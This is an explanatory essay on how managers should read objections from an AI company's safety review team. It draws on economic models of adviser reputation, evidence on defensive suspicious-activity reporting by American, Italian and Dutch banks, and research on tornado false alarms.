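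Two managers both think that base rates of 5 and 50 percent are equally likely. The first starts out thinking that the team is as likely to be selective as indiscriminate. After two objections, this manager is 90 percent sure that the team is indiscriminate, and has raised the chance that the product line is dangerous only from 50 to 54 percent. The second manager starts out 95 percent sure that the team is selective. After the same two objections, this manager is still 68 percent sure of that and now sees a 78 percent chance that the product line is dangerous. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly. They could settle their disagreement by asking the team to review something dull, such as a small update to an old model, because an indiscriminate team would object to that too.

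### How advisers earn trust and use it up

A team that understands this arithmetic could give a clearance just to look selective. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models this kind of calculation. The decision-maker doesn't know whether the adviser is an ally, who tells the truth, or an opponent, who wants the decision to go wrong. The truth comes out after each decision, so an opponent has a reason to be truthful for a while, because a trusted adviser can do more damage with a lie.

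If the decision-maker starts at even odds and an opponent would tell the truth half the time, three true reports raise the chance that the adviser is an ally to 89 percent. One lie exposes an opponent, so it makes sense for an opponent to save the lie for a decision that matters. In Sobel's model, advisers earn trust by giving information that is both accurate and valuable. This seems right, because an opponent gives up almost nothing by telling the truth about a trivial launch. A series of easy clearances should therefore not impress managers very much.

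In *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, Benabou and Laroque (1992) made the adviser's information imperfect, as a stock-market tipster's would be. Honest advisers also make mistakes, so a false report no longer proves bad intent. If an honest adviser is right 90 percent of the time, a false report cuts the chance that the adviser is honest from 89 to 62 percent instead of to zero. An opportunist can rebuild that trust and mislead people again, without anyone ever being certain of the adviser's motives.

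Few safety reviewers are opponents of their own company in this sense. But a team that badly wants to stop one launch might clear a few marginal ones first and then overstate its case. There is some evidence that people save up their credibility. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which a leader knew how well a joint investment was likely to pay and could recommend it to followers, who often stood to gain less than the leader did. Leaders passed up recommendations that might have made them money so that followers would keep believing them. A safety team with the same habit would keep quiet about small dangers so that managers listen when it reports a large one.

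### When an honest adviser hides a true warning

An objection makes a team look less selective even when the objection turns out to be right. Suppose the company overrules a team's first objection and the launch does serious harm. A selective team objects to 80 percent of dangerous launches and an indiscriminate team objects to every launch, so the chance that this team is selective falls from 50 to 44 percent. If the launch turns out to be harmless, the chance falls to under 10 percent. A clearance proves that the team is selective, even if the launch ends in disaster, because an indiscriminate team never clears one.

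Morris (2001) showed in *Political Correctness* that a pattern like this can lead an honest adviser to lie. In the model, there are two decisions, and everyone learns the truth about the first before the second is made. The adviser is either honest or biased towards one particular decision. An honest adviser has exactly the decision-maker's goals and doesn't value her reputation for its own sake. Morris's example is a social scientist who concludes that affirmative action is a bad way to fight racism but won't say so, because listeners who took her for a racist would discount her advice on everything else.

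For a safety team, the biased type is an alarmist who warns about every launch. Suppose alarmists and honest advisers are equally common, half of all launches are dangerous, and an honest adviser's evidence is right 75 percent of the time. A warning about the first launch raises the decision-maker's estimate of the probability of danger from 50 to 58 percent. If that warning proves right, a warning about the second launch will raise the estimate from 50 to 57 percent, and if it proves wrong, to only 53 percent. But if the adviser clears the first launch, the decision-maker knows the adviser is not an alarmist, and a warning about the second launch will raise the estimate to 75 percent. An honest adviser who sees signs of danger in the first launch therefore has to weigh warning about it, which would improve that decision, against clearing it, which would give later warnings more influence.

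With these numbers, and with losses that grow as the square of the decision-maker's error, the honest adviser should tell the truth unless the second decision matters about twelve times as much as the first. That is a large ratio for a single decision, but for a team that expects to review dozens more launches, those reviews together could plausibly matter that much, especially when the current launch is minor.

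Morris found that if the future matters enough, the first round of advice contains no information. As honest advisers hold back more of their warnings to avoid being taken for alarmists, each remaining warning is more likely to come from an alarmist. Decision-makers then discount warnings more heavily, and alarmists also lose their reason to give them. In the end both types talk in the same way, and decision-makers learn nothing from them.

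This doesn't happen in Sobel's model because an opponent there may lie in either direction, so neither answer looks suspicious. Managers suspect a safety team of leaning only one way. Morris's result also depends on the adviser having evidence that can't be shown to anyone. If advisers could prove afterwards what they had seen, concern for their reputation could keep them honest. A reviewer who simply dislikes lying is also more likely to keep reporting honestly. Tracking reputations restrains alarmists and helps identify them, so managers shouldn't necessarily stop. Morris found that whether these benefits outweigh the loss of honest warnings depends on the case.

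Under some conditions, unbiased experts also deliberately take the unpopular position to improve their reputation (Chen and Ishida, 2014). A manager therefore can't treat a blunt objection as proof of honesty.

### How the fear of a bad name can end all advice

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) models the adviser as a car mechanic. Each car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants every customer to get the right repair, while a dishonest one replaces every engine. Each motorist comes once, knows which repairs earlier customers got but not which ones they needed, and can leave without hiring the mechanic. Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to a motorist and the wrong one is worth −2.

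Suppose that 1 mechanic in 100 is dishonest. If honest mechanics always choose the right repair, each engine replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is dishonest. After eight in a row, the probability is 72 percent, and no sensible motorist would hire the mechanic. An honest mechanic who has replaced seven engines in a row may find that the eighth car needs a new engine too. Replacing it will end the business. A tune-up will leave this customer with a broken car, but it will prove that the mechanic is honest, since dishonest mechanics never do tune-ups. *Reputation in Markets*, a set of lecture notes by Wolitzky (2024), derives how patient the mechanic must be to choose the tune-up. With these payoffs, the mechanic will choose it if tomorrow's customer matters at least three quarters as much as today's.

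The eighth motorist can also work this out and drives away, because a mechanic who will do a tune-up whatever the car needs is useless. Seven replacements in a row would therefore leave the mechanic with no more customers, so the mechanic is tempted to do a tune-up on the seventh car whatever it needs. The same reasoning applies to each earlier car, back to the first, so nobody hires the mechanic even though 99 mechanics in 100 are honest.

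A safety team in this position would approve a launch it believed was dangerous, just to show that it can approve one. Project leaders would expect this and stop asking for its advice.

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) showed in *When is Reputation Bad?* that such a complete collapse needs special conditions. Customers must be free to walk away, and when they do, later customers must learn nothing new about the mechanic. Every kind of behaviour that would attract customers must also carry some risk of looking dishonest. Telling later customers whether the repaired cars worked helps only if that information is perfectly accurate. Having enough mechanics who would do the right repair regardless of the effect on their reputation also helps, but when both they and dishonest mechanics are rare, they must far outnumber the dishonest ones to prevent the collapse.

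A company can remove the first condition by requiring a review of every launch. Managers may then ignore the team, but they can't stop it from adding verdicts to its record, so it always has a chance to recover its reputation. Ely and Välimäki also showed that the loss is avoidable when everyone has a long-term interest, as executives who decide on one launch after another presumably do. The danger seems greater early in a project, when product staff can choose whether to consult the safety team.

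### Advisers who want to look competent

A reviewer may worry more about seeming bad at the job than about seeming biased. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) studied advisers who don't care about the decision and want only a reputation for being well informed. The listener judges them by comparing their advice with what turns out to be true.

Suppose that competent reviewers read the evidence correctly 90 percent of the time, and incompetent ones do no better than a coin toss. A reviewer who is equally likely to be either sees signs of danger in a launch. At a base rate of 5 percent, those signs raise the probability of danger to about 11 percent. That is just above the earlier example's 10 percent threshold for a hold, but the launch is still probably safe. If managers assume that the verdict reflects what the reviewer saw, and later learn whether the launch was dangerous, the reviewer can expect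 an objection to lower the probability they assign to the reviewer being competent from 50 to 22 percent on average. A clearance would raise it to 59 percent. The reviewer therefore clears the launch, and the company loses a warning it would have wanted.

This reviewer agrees with what managers already believe because that is the best way to turn out right, not to please them. In a company where managers expected most launches to be dangerous, the same motive would produce unnecessary objections, so a high count of objections might partly reflect management's fears. Managers who know about this motive will discount the advice, but they can't recover what the reviewer left out. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that even the most informative advice of this kind comes down to two messages at most, so managers can learn from it which way the evidence points but not how strongly.

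Competition between advisers can reverse the result. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models a judge who has to choose between two speakers, an expert and a quack who knows nothing about the question. Both speakers want only to be chosen, and the judge has a little private evidence that can expose some false claims. When both claims fit that evidence, the judge can favour the speaker with the more extreme one. This removes the quack's advantage from making safe, moderate claims and leaves the expert free to tell the truth. If the judge tosses a coin instead, the pressure to make moderate claims returns. A manager choosing between two review teams could use the same rule and, when neither report conflicts with the known facts, lean towards the more surprising one. The usual situation is quite different, because a company has one safety team and no reason to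 assume that a rival would be a quack.

Timing affects reputation too. Smirnov and Starkov (2026), in *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, study an analyst who chooses when to predict a future event. Any prediction damages the analyst's reputation at first, and a late one damages it more, while staying silent slowly improves it. Early predictions are also more credible and more informative. By this logic, a reviewer with doubts about a model should raise them months before launch, although it will be tempting to stay silent for longer to build a better reputation.

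### When nobody learns whether the objection was right

In *Professional Advice*, an early version of their work, Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999) explicitly assume that the truth comes out whatever the adviser says and whatever the listener decides. Morris assumes the same. This assumption fails when a launch is stopped, because no one learns whether the launch would have done harm. When OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, it still had the test results but gave up the chance to see what the model would have done after public release.

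If managers heed every objection from the selective team, 14 launches don't happen, and nobody finds out that four of them would have been disasters. The other 86 go ahead with the team's approval, and one ends in disaster. The team has prevented four of the five disasters, but its visible record is 14 delays and one mistake. If managers had ignored the objections, they would have seen four disasters that the team had warned them about, and the team would look far better.

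Heeding only some of the objections can be even more misleading, because the team's visible record gets worse as managers get better at choosing which ones to heed. If managers are very good at telling strong objections from weak ones, they will heed the four that concern dangerous launches and overrule the other ten. Those ten launches will all turn out fine, and anyone who checks the record will find that the team was wrong every time the company overruled it.

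The missing outcomes also make it harder to tell an indiscriminate team from a dangerous product line. After two objections, the manager who started at even odds saw a 54 percent chance that the line was dangerous. If both launches had gone ahead, that figure would have risen to 99 percent after two disasters or fallen to 22 percent after two harmless launches. If the company holds both, it stays at 54 percent. Nobody should launch a possibly catastrophic model to test the safety team's judgment, so managers have to rely on other evidence, such as further internal tests or a release to a few users.

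A different error arises when the fault is fixed. Suppose a team objects because a model gives usable instructions for making a poison. Engineers retrain the model, it goes on sale, and no one comes to harm. Someone who compares the objection with the outcome will count a false alarm, even though the objection prevented the harm. If the selective team's four correct objections all lead to successful repairs, its record will show 14 objections and no disasters, just as it would if all 14 had been false alarms. The objection was about the original model, so that is the version to test. A company that keeps a copy can run the same checks on the original and the repaired model.

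Even when a launch goes ahead unchanged, the outcome may be weak evidence about whether the warning was right. A reviewer who puts the chance of serious harm at 10 percent expects no serious harm in nine launches out of ten. Suppose a manager thinks this reviewer and a colleague who puts the risk at 1 percent are equally likely to be right. One harmless launch lowers the probability that the reviewer is right from 50 to 48 percent, and ten lower it to 28 percent. It takes 31 to bring it down to 5 percent, and few companies release that many comparable models before the technology changes. Serious harm on the first launch would raise it to 91 percent. A manager who dismisses the reviewer after two or three harmless launches has learned much less than they think. Scoring many forecasts together is more informative, but only if reviewers state their probabilities as numbers.

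When stopping a launch reveals nothing about whether it would have gone well, a reviewer who wants to look competent may object too often instead of too seldom. The title of Camara (2019), *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, describes this temptation. In the model in Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, the decision-maker always follows advice to play safe, so the expert's reputation can change only when a risky project goes ahead. If a cleared launch that goes well adds 1 point to a reviewer's standing and one that goes badly takes away 9, the reviewer will clear only launches that are at least 90 percent likely to go well. Respected experts may become even more cautious. If the penalty for failure grows to 19 points as their standing rises, and the reward for success stays the same, they will want to be 95 percent sure.

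Reviewers who want to look competent therefore lean towards what managers already believe if the truth always comes out, and towards objecting if an objection keeps the truth hidden. AI companies are mostly in the second situation. However, Lukyanov and Vlasova assume that objecting does not itself affect an expert's reputation, whereas in Morris's model it always lowers it. Real reviewers probably feel both pressures. Those whom managers already suspect of alarmism have more reason to hold back, while those with a long-established good reputation have more reason to object when in doubt.

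Reviewers can also protect themselves by being vague. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) compares plain advice to act with advice to act only under a stated condition. In one case that fits the model, adding the condition raises the share of correct decisions from 50 to 70 percent, but it also puts the expert's reputation at risk. The chance that the expert is competent starts at 50 percent, then rises to 64 percent if the conditional advice works and falls to 17 percent if it fails. Plain advice leaves it at 50 percent either way. An expert who would lose more from looking incompetent than they would gain from looking competent may leave out the condition, even though they want the decision to go well. A reviewer in the same position would write that a model "raises concerns" without saying which failure to expect or when. Davies's analysis suggests that managers who want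 precise objections should make sure that the reviewer's job doesn't depend on whether they prove right.

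## Why compliance staff report too much, and what that does to their reports

A reviewer who clears a launch that ends in disaster will have to explain the decision, whereas objecting to a safe launch may irritate colleagues but leaves no identifiable victim. *Defensive reporting* means raising concerns mainly to avoid blame for staying silent. Economists have studied it most closely in banks, which must tell the authorities about customers who seem to be laundering money. Banks file millions of these reports, so there is far more evidence about them than about objections to AI launches.

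### How banks report their customers

American banks file an automatic report on any cash transaction above $10,000. Criminals know the limit and split their deposits to stay below it. In 1996 the United States therefore added the suspicious activity report, which a bank files when its staff think something looks wrong. The rules leave "suspicious" vague so that launderers cannot plan around a definition. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury that shares them with police and prosecutors.

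Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, points out that authorities fine banks for failing to report transactions that later turn out to be laundering, but not for reporting innocent customers. AmSouth Bank had to pay $50 million in 2004, and Riggs Bank $25 million. Formally, a bank's offence is having poor procedures, but authorities judge those procedures by whether the bank reported what looks suspicious in hindsight.

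Compliance staff report too much partly because a missed report is easier to notice than a needless one. When police catch a launderer, anyone with access to the files can check whether the bank had reported the transaction. A needless report usually stays in a database. These reports rarely become public, though one did when a bank reported Bob Dole, the former Senate leader and presidential candidate. Unger and van Waarden (2009) note in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* that American law also tries to protect banks from lawsuits by the customers they report.

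### What fines do to the information in a report

Takáts built a model to explain how more reports could mean less information, and published the final version in a journal in 2011. In the model, a bank handles a single transaction that may or may not be laundering. If the bank pays to monitor the transaction, it sees a high or low signal that is usually right. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The government sees only whether the bank filed, because a short form can't convey everything that branch staff know about a customer. The government chooses how much effort to put into investigating, which determines how likely it is to discover the truth. If it prosecutes a laundering case that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

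Suppose that 10 percent of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 80 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 transactions, the signal is high for 80 of the 100 that are laundering and for 180 of the 900 that are innocent. A bank that reports only high signals files 260 reports, and by Bayes' rule the probability of laundering is 31 percent after a report and 2.7 percent without one. If the bank lowers its threshold and reports everything, the probability after a report is 10 percent, the same as before it, so the government learns nothing from the report.

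The government bases its effort on these probabilities. Suppose that with no information it would investigate 20 percent of transactions, or 200, and find 20 laundering cases. (The signal and base rate are illustrative, as are the costs and fines below.) With selective reports, it investigates about 62 percent of reported transactions and 5 percent of the others. The total is still about 200 investigations, but they now turn up 50 cases. If banks report all 1,000 transactions, the government again investigates 20 percent of them and finds 20 cases. Very high fines therefore lead to no more prosecutions than no fines at all, because reports on every transaction don't help the government choose which ones to investigate. The country is worse off than with no fines, since the banks have also paid for monitoring and paperwork.

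The size of the fine determines which of these outcomes occurs. Suppose a bank pays $100 to monitor a transaction and another $100 to file a report, and the fine for a missed case is $50,000. After a low signal, the expected fine for not filing is only $73, because the transaction is probably innocent and the government will probably not look. That is less than the cost of filing, so the bank doesn't file. After a high signal, the expected fine is about $830, so it files. If the fine doubles to $100,000, the expected fine after a low signal rises to $146, and the bank reports everything. If the fine is $5,000, it is cheaper for the bank to skip both monitoring and reporting and pay the occasional fine.

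| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Chance of laundering after a report | Cases prosecuted out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about $7,900 | Neither monitors nor reports | No reports | 20 |
| About $29,000 to $68,000 | Monitors and reports high signals | 31% | 50 |
| Above about $68,000 | Monitors and reports everything | 10% | 20 |

When the fine is between $7,900 and $29,000, neither side can settle on a fixed strategy. If the bank reports nothing, the government investigates 20 percent of all transactions, and the bank then risks enough in fines that it does better to start reporting. Once the bank reports selectively, the government investigates only 5 percent of unreported transactions. The bank then seldom has to pay the fine, so it does better to stop reporting.

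A bank's fear of staying silent depends on the fine multiplied by the chance of discovery. If laundering becomes more harmful, the government investigates harder, so the same fine has a stronger effect. In this example, a 50% increase in harm lowers the highest useful fine from about $68,000 to $46,000. Takáts concludes that fines should fall when the crime becomes more serious, although the natural response is to raise them, as the United States did after the attacks of September 2001. At an AI company, inquiries after accidents are likely to become more thorough as models become more dangerous, so less personal blame could be enough to make reviewers object to everything.

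Paperwork can also be useful in this model, because the cost of filing is the only thing that discourages a needless report. If monitoring costs $400 instead of $100, no fine can make the bank report selectively. Selective reporting is better for the bank than doing nothing only if the fine is at least $99,000, but above $68,000 the bank would rather report everything. Takáts proposes a fee for each report. A $100 fee raises the cost of filing to $200, and any fine between about $105,000 and $137,000 then makes the bank monitor carefully and report selectively. In effect, the fee charges the bank for reducing the value of everyone else's reports. The government could return the money to the banks as a group, since the fee works by changing their decisions about individual reports. Takáts also suggests a period without fines for banks that have reported well.

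### The American evidence

FinCEN's fines for failing to report suspicious activity grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $24.5 million in 2003 and $35 million in 2004. Other penalties had been rising since the 1990s. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005, FinCEN warned that banks seemed to be filing reports whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

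All of this fits the model, but national trends cannot show that fines caused the change. Prosecutions began to fall before FinCEN imposed its first fines and before reporting accelerated. The 2001 attacks changed both the law and the priorities of investigators, who might have brought fewer laundering cases even if the reports had been excellent. The prosecution figures also count only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so they leave out a report that helped convict a drug trafficker of trafficking. Takáts assumes the amount of laundering stayed about the same, and the available estimates support him, but laundering is hard to measure because criminals try to hide it. Above all, there was no comparison group of similar banks that faced lower fines in the same years.

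### What happened when Italian inspectors called

*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) covers 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013, of which 325 had an inspection in that period. It compares the change in reporting at inspected banks with the change at similar banks that had no inspection. Inspections raised the number of reports by about 18 percent.

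Italy's financial intelligence unit, the agency that receives the reports, rates the risk in each one, so the researchers could check whether the extra reports were low-quality. After an inspection, the average bank filed about 1.6 more low-rated reports each quarter and 1.7 more high-rated ones. The share of high-rated reports did not change significantly, so the agency had more good leads and there was no sign of dilution. Most of the increase came from inspections that ended in disciplinary action, from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine. Inspections without consequences had little clear effect.

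The banks also rate the risk in their own reports. The share they marked as high-risk rose by about 7 percentage points after an inspection, but the agency's ratings showed no such increase. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks either believed they were finding riskier transactions or wanted to look more diligent. A safety team has the same temptation to label every objection "serious". In Italy, the inflation was visible only because the agency graded the reports too.

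The Italian results are consistent with Takáts's model, in which fines improve the information until they become excessive. Before the inspections, half of the inspected banks filed at most two reports a quarter. Many were probably reporting too little, so a reprimand may have moved them from the first row of the table towards the second. The study provides little evidence about how a reprimand would affect banks that already reported almost everything. The inspectors also did not choose banks at random, so the result depends on how well the researchers adjusted for differences between banks.

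*Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) gives a less favourable picture. It covers Italian provinces from 2009 to 2012, just after new rules had directed banks to rely more on their own judgement of risk. The researchers conclude that banks began to report on weaker evidence. The agency dismissed 7.5 percent of the laundering reports it analysed in 2008, 20.7 percent in 2009 and 13.1 percent in 2010. The figure fell to 4 percent in 2011, which the researchers attribute to a new computer system at the agency.

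This evidence is indirect because the researchers could not observe how much suspicion a bank required before filing a report. They inferred it from the number of reports relative to crimes such as fraud and drug trafficking. A province with more reports for the same amount of crime counts as having a lower threshold, even if its banks became better at spotting launderers. The paper's text also describes the relation between the threshold and the rate of laundering as negative, but the sign in its results table is positive. The rise in dismissals is more persuasive evidence, at least for the first two years.

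In the theory behind the study, needless reports may also have a benefit. If banks lower their threshold from a very high level, they report more innocent customers, but they also make laundering riskier, so some launderers may give up. Mistaken reports can therefore rise while crime falls. A strict safety team might have a similar effect if engineers expect an objection and fix problems before the review. The team's record of correct objections would then look worse as the products improved.

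### The Dutch exception

In the Netherlands, reporting fell while convictions rose. Unger and van Waarden report that Dutch businesses, excluding money-transfer firms, filed 50,631 reports in 2005 and 25,093 in 2007. Convictions for money laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007. The Dutch authorities judged nearly half of the banks' reports suspicious enough to pass on.

Dutch banks had little reason to report defensively. The maximum fine for failing to report was 150,000 euros, most fines were below 12,000, and the chance of being fined was close to zero. Trade associations had helped write the new reporting criteria, and the authorities generally preferred advice to punishment. Unger and van Waarden doubt that the United States could simply copy the low fines, because its legal system relies on severe penalties and private lawsuits.

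The Dutch agency could also do more with a weak report than the government in Takáts's model can. It compared reports with police files, tax records and company registers, so it might notice that someone who had bought expensive jewellery had a very low income. A well-informed recipient can recover some of the information a crude report leaves out, although in this case doing so somewhat reduced citizens' privacy.

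Other changes may explain part of the Dutch success. In 2005 the authorities raised the threshold for reporting certain transactions from 10,000 to 15,000 euros, which would have reduced the number of bank reports even if banks had not become more selective. Laundering had been a separate offence only since 2001, so convictions were likely to rise from a low starting point. If money-transfer firms are included, total reports rose to 214,040 in 2007. The Dutch case shows that a system with weak penalties can produce useful reports, but it does not show that the weak penalties made them useful.

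### American reporting today

American banks have not become more selective since Takáts wrote. Banks and similar institutions filed 649,000 suspicious activity reports in 2007. Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed more than 2.19 million in 2025, up nearly 8 percent in a year, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). Penalties have grown even faster. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties on just three businesses in fiscal 2025, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Reports from all kinds of businesses rose from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022 to 4.8 million in fiscal 2025.

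Investigators do use these reports. Of the investigations that IRS Criminal Investigation opened in fiscal 2025, 11.7 percent started with a report that a business had filed under the Bank Secrecy Act, usually a suspicious activity report. In 88.6 percent, the main subject appeared in at least one Bank Secrecy Act filing, which could also be a routine cash report. About 20,000 suspicious activity reports that year concerned people under investigation in five large FBI programmes. That is 0.4 percent of the annual total, but many other agencies use the reports too, so the overall rate of use must be higher.

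These figures suggest that agents use the reports more often as an archive than as alerts. Agents who already have a suspect search the database for the name, and FinCEN counted almost 64 million searches in the year. Dilution does much less harm to this use, because a needless report about one customer does not hide a useful report about another. Takáts's model covers only the use of reports as alerts. A safety team's old objections could likewise help engineers trace a failure, even if nobody acted on them at the time, but objections meant to prevent the failure would still not have done so.

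The rules may now change in the direction that Takáts recommended. FinCEN (2026) proposed in April that banks concentrate on higher-risk customers and activities. Other banking regulators joined the proposal. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly (2026 Q3)* (2026) says that the Federal Reserve followed in July with a similar plan, under which it would act against "significant or systemic" failures rather than isolated ones. A bank would then have less to fear from a single missed case but could still be penalized for not monitoring at all. If bank staff believe that regulators will act this way, the change should reduce defensive reporting without making banks careless. However, according to the consulting firm K2 Integrity, FinCEN's proposal leaves out reforms to the reporting requirements themselves.

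### How risk officers gain influence

Money-laundering reports go to strangers in government, but compliance and risk officers give most of their advice to executives in their own firm, who may have worked with them for years. When they advise executives, their position is closer to that of an AI safety team.

*How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2015) follows risk managers at two large British banks over five years. It finds that they gained influence through personal connections with decision-makers and through what it calls toolmaking. Toolmaking meant developing and adapting their own methods of measuring and presenting risk, in a form that other managers could understand and use, instead of only operating tools others had given them. For an AI safety team, the equivalent might be a test that product engineers choose to run during development, so that the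 team's expertise affects the product before anyone has to object. Two banks are too few to show that this works generally, and a manager's influence is not proof that the bank made better decisions.

Some larger studies compare the standing of risk officers with how their banks fared. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at American bank holding companies. It covered, for example, whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Companies with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks did better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive.

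These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to give safety staff more authority, but a bank's caution may explain both why it promotes its risk officers and why it avoids bad loans. The studies also did not count objections, so we cannot tell from them whether the powerful officers objected rarely, or objected often and had enough authority that people still listened.

### What carries over to an AI safety team

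Safety reviewers most resemble banks when they are blamed for staying silent. If a company holds its reviewers responsible for every danger they miss but never examines their needless objections, the reviewers have the same reason as a bank to report weak suspicions. This is true even if they are honest and agree with the company about how much risk is acceptable. A manager who sees too many objections should therefore look at how the company treats people who clear a launch that goes wrong before deciding that the team is timid or biased. Replacing the reviewers would not help if their successors faced the same penalties.

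Nobody can read 4.8 million reports closely, but an AI company makes few enough major launches that an executive can read every objection and question the person who wrote it. Safety reviewers can also attach their evidence, while the bank in Takáts's model can only file or not file. If executives take the time to read the objections, much of the dilution in his model should disappear. But a company with so few launches cannot compare thousands of reports, as the Italian authorities did, to see whether their quality has changed.

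A needless objection also has consequences for the reviewer. A suspicious activity report takes the bank a few hours of paperwork at most, and the customer usually never learns of it. An objection to a launch can delay the work of hundreds of colleagues, who will know which team was responsible. Their annoyance discourages objections much as Takáts's fee discourages reports, but no one has set it at a sensible level. In a company where it is mild, reviewers who fear blame for missed dangers could still object to every launch. Where it is severe, they may keep quiet about real dangers, and adding a fee or quota on objections would make that worse.

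## Whether people stop responding to frequent warnings

Under Bayes' rule, a manager should give less weight to warnings that are usually wrong. Real people may not do this, or they may overdo it and ignore good warnings too.

There are two reasons an executive might become less responsive to a team that objects often. The executive may have learned that most of the team's objections are weak, and so give each new one less weight. Or the executive may have stopped paying attention, either through *habituation*, a fading response to anything that keeps repeating, or because there are more warnings than anyone can examine. Strong evidence should still persuade an executive who discounts the objections, but one who is habituated or overloaded may never look at it.

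### Tornado warnings

The US National Weather Service warns people to take shelter when its forecasters see a tornado or think one is about to form. About three quarters of these warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the area while the warning lasts. Meteorologists call this share of warnings the *false-alarm ratio*. (The false-alarm rate used earlier is instead a share of safe launches.) The selective team from the 100-launch example makes 10 needless objections out of 14, a ratio of 71 percent, and the broad team's ratio is 92 percent. Tornado warnings are therefore about as reliable as the selective team's objections.

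*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio, after adjusting for storm strength and other factors. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, a fairly ordinary difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries.

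These are large effects, but casualty figures don't show whether anyone took shelter. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in other ways. For example, their tornadoes might be harder to see coming. Statistical adjustment can only account for measured differences.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), looked at behaviour more directly. Between 2008 and 2010 they telephoned 804 people in 17 places, within about a month of a severe storm, and asked what they had done. Where a county's false-alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a person had taken any protective action were about 18 percent lower, and the odds of sheltering instead of doing nothing were about 39 percent lower. For someone otherwise equally likely to shelter or do nothing, the second figure would lower the chance of sheltering from 50 percent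 to 38 percent.

People didn't seem to know how often the warnings were wrong. Nearly two thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale that went up to 10, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50 percent in most areas. Their ratings also didn't predict what they did, so if false alarms changed their behaviour, it wasn't because they had tracked how often false alarms happened.

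The study included 804 interviews, but everyone in the same place had the same false-alarm ratio, so it compared at most 17 ratios, which weakens the evidence. The ratio also included the year of the storm. If that storm was a false alarm, it would have raised the local ratio and given residents less reason to shelter, which could produce the same pattern even if residents had not lost trust in warnings. Only 11 percent of the households took part, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

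Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The false-alarm ratio in participants' counties averaged 87 to 88 percent, and about 30 percent of participants lived where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been a false alarm. The ratio didn't predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. The estimates imply that a ratio 10 points higher went with 3 to 6 percent higher odds of acting, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. They are also precise enough to make a fall of 18 percent, like the one in the telephone study, look unlikely for this group.

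Lim and colleagues also included the number of warnings in each county, which averaged about 13 over five years. Among counties with the same false-alarm ratio, each additional warning was associated with about 1 percent higher odds of acting, which again is not a clear effect. This is the closest the tornado research comes to testing frequency with quality held fixed, and it gives no sign that people tire of warnings. Thirteen warnings in five years is not many, but it may be close to the number of major launches that an executive reviews.

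### Why the tornado studies disagree

Timing may explain part of the conflict. Trainor and colleagues asked about a storm in the past few weeks, while Lim and colleagues asked people to recall a past tornado, and faulty memories could hide a modest effect. The false-alarm ratios in the southeastern counties were also already near 90 percent, so a survey there would miss the effect if trust mostly falls as the ratio climbs from, say, 40 to 70 percent.

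People may also have become better at checking warnings. As Lim and colleagues point out, the telephone interviews took place before social media and emergency alerts on mobile phones were widespread. In the later surveys, 55 percent said that after a false alarm they would look for more information before deciding whether to act on the next warning. Someone who checks the weather radar before going to the basement has discounted the warning without ignoring it, and will presumably still take shelter if the radar shows a tornado coming. Checking takes time, which matters a great deal with a tornado and usually much less with a launch.

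People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41 percent described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, and 35 percent described a warning given without good reason. The official false alarm ratio counts both the same way. An executive may well forgive a reviewer who objected because of an alarming test result that later proved misleading, but be less patient with one who had no particular evidence.

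False alarms probably have a modest effect on whether people respond to warnings, and that effect varies from place to place. The case for a large effect depends on 17 places and on casualty figures that don't record what people did.

The effect could still be larger in a company. Lim and colleagues' participants reported much more relief and gratitude when a tornado did not arrive than they felt during the warning. A product manager whose launch was delayed a month by a needless objection is unlikely to be grateful. Residents also estimated their local false-alarm ratio at 39 percent on average, less than half the true figure, and nobody officially tells them when a warning was false. Executives are more likely to remember who delayed a launch and why.

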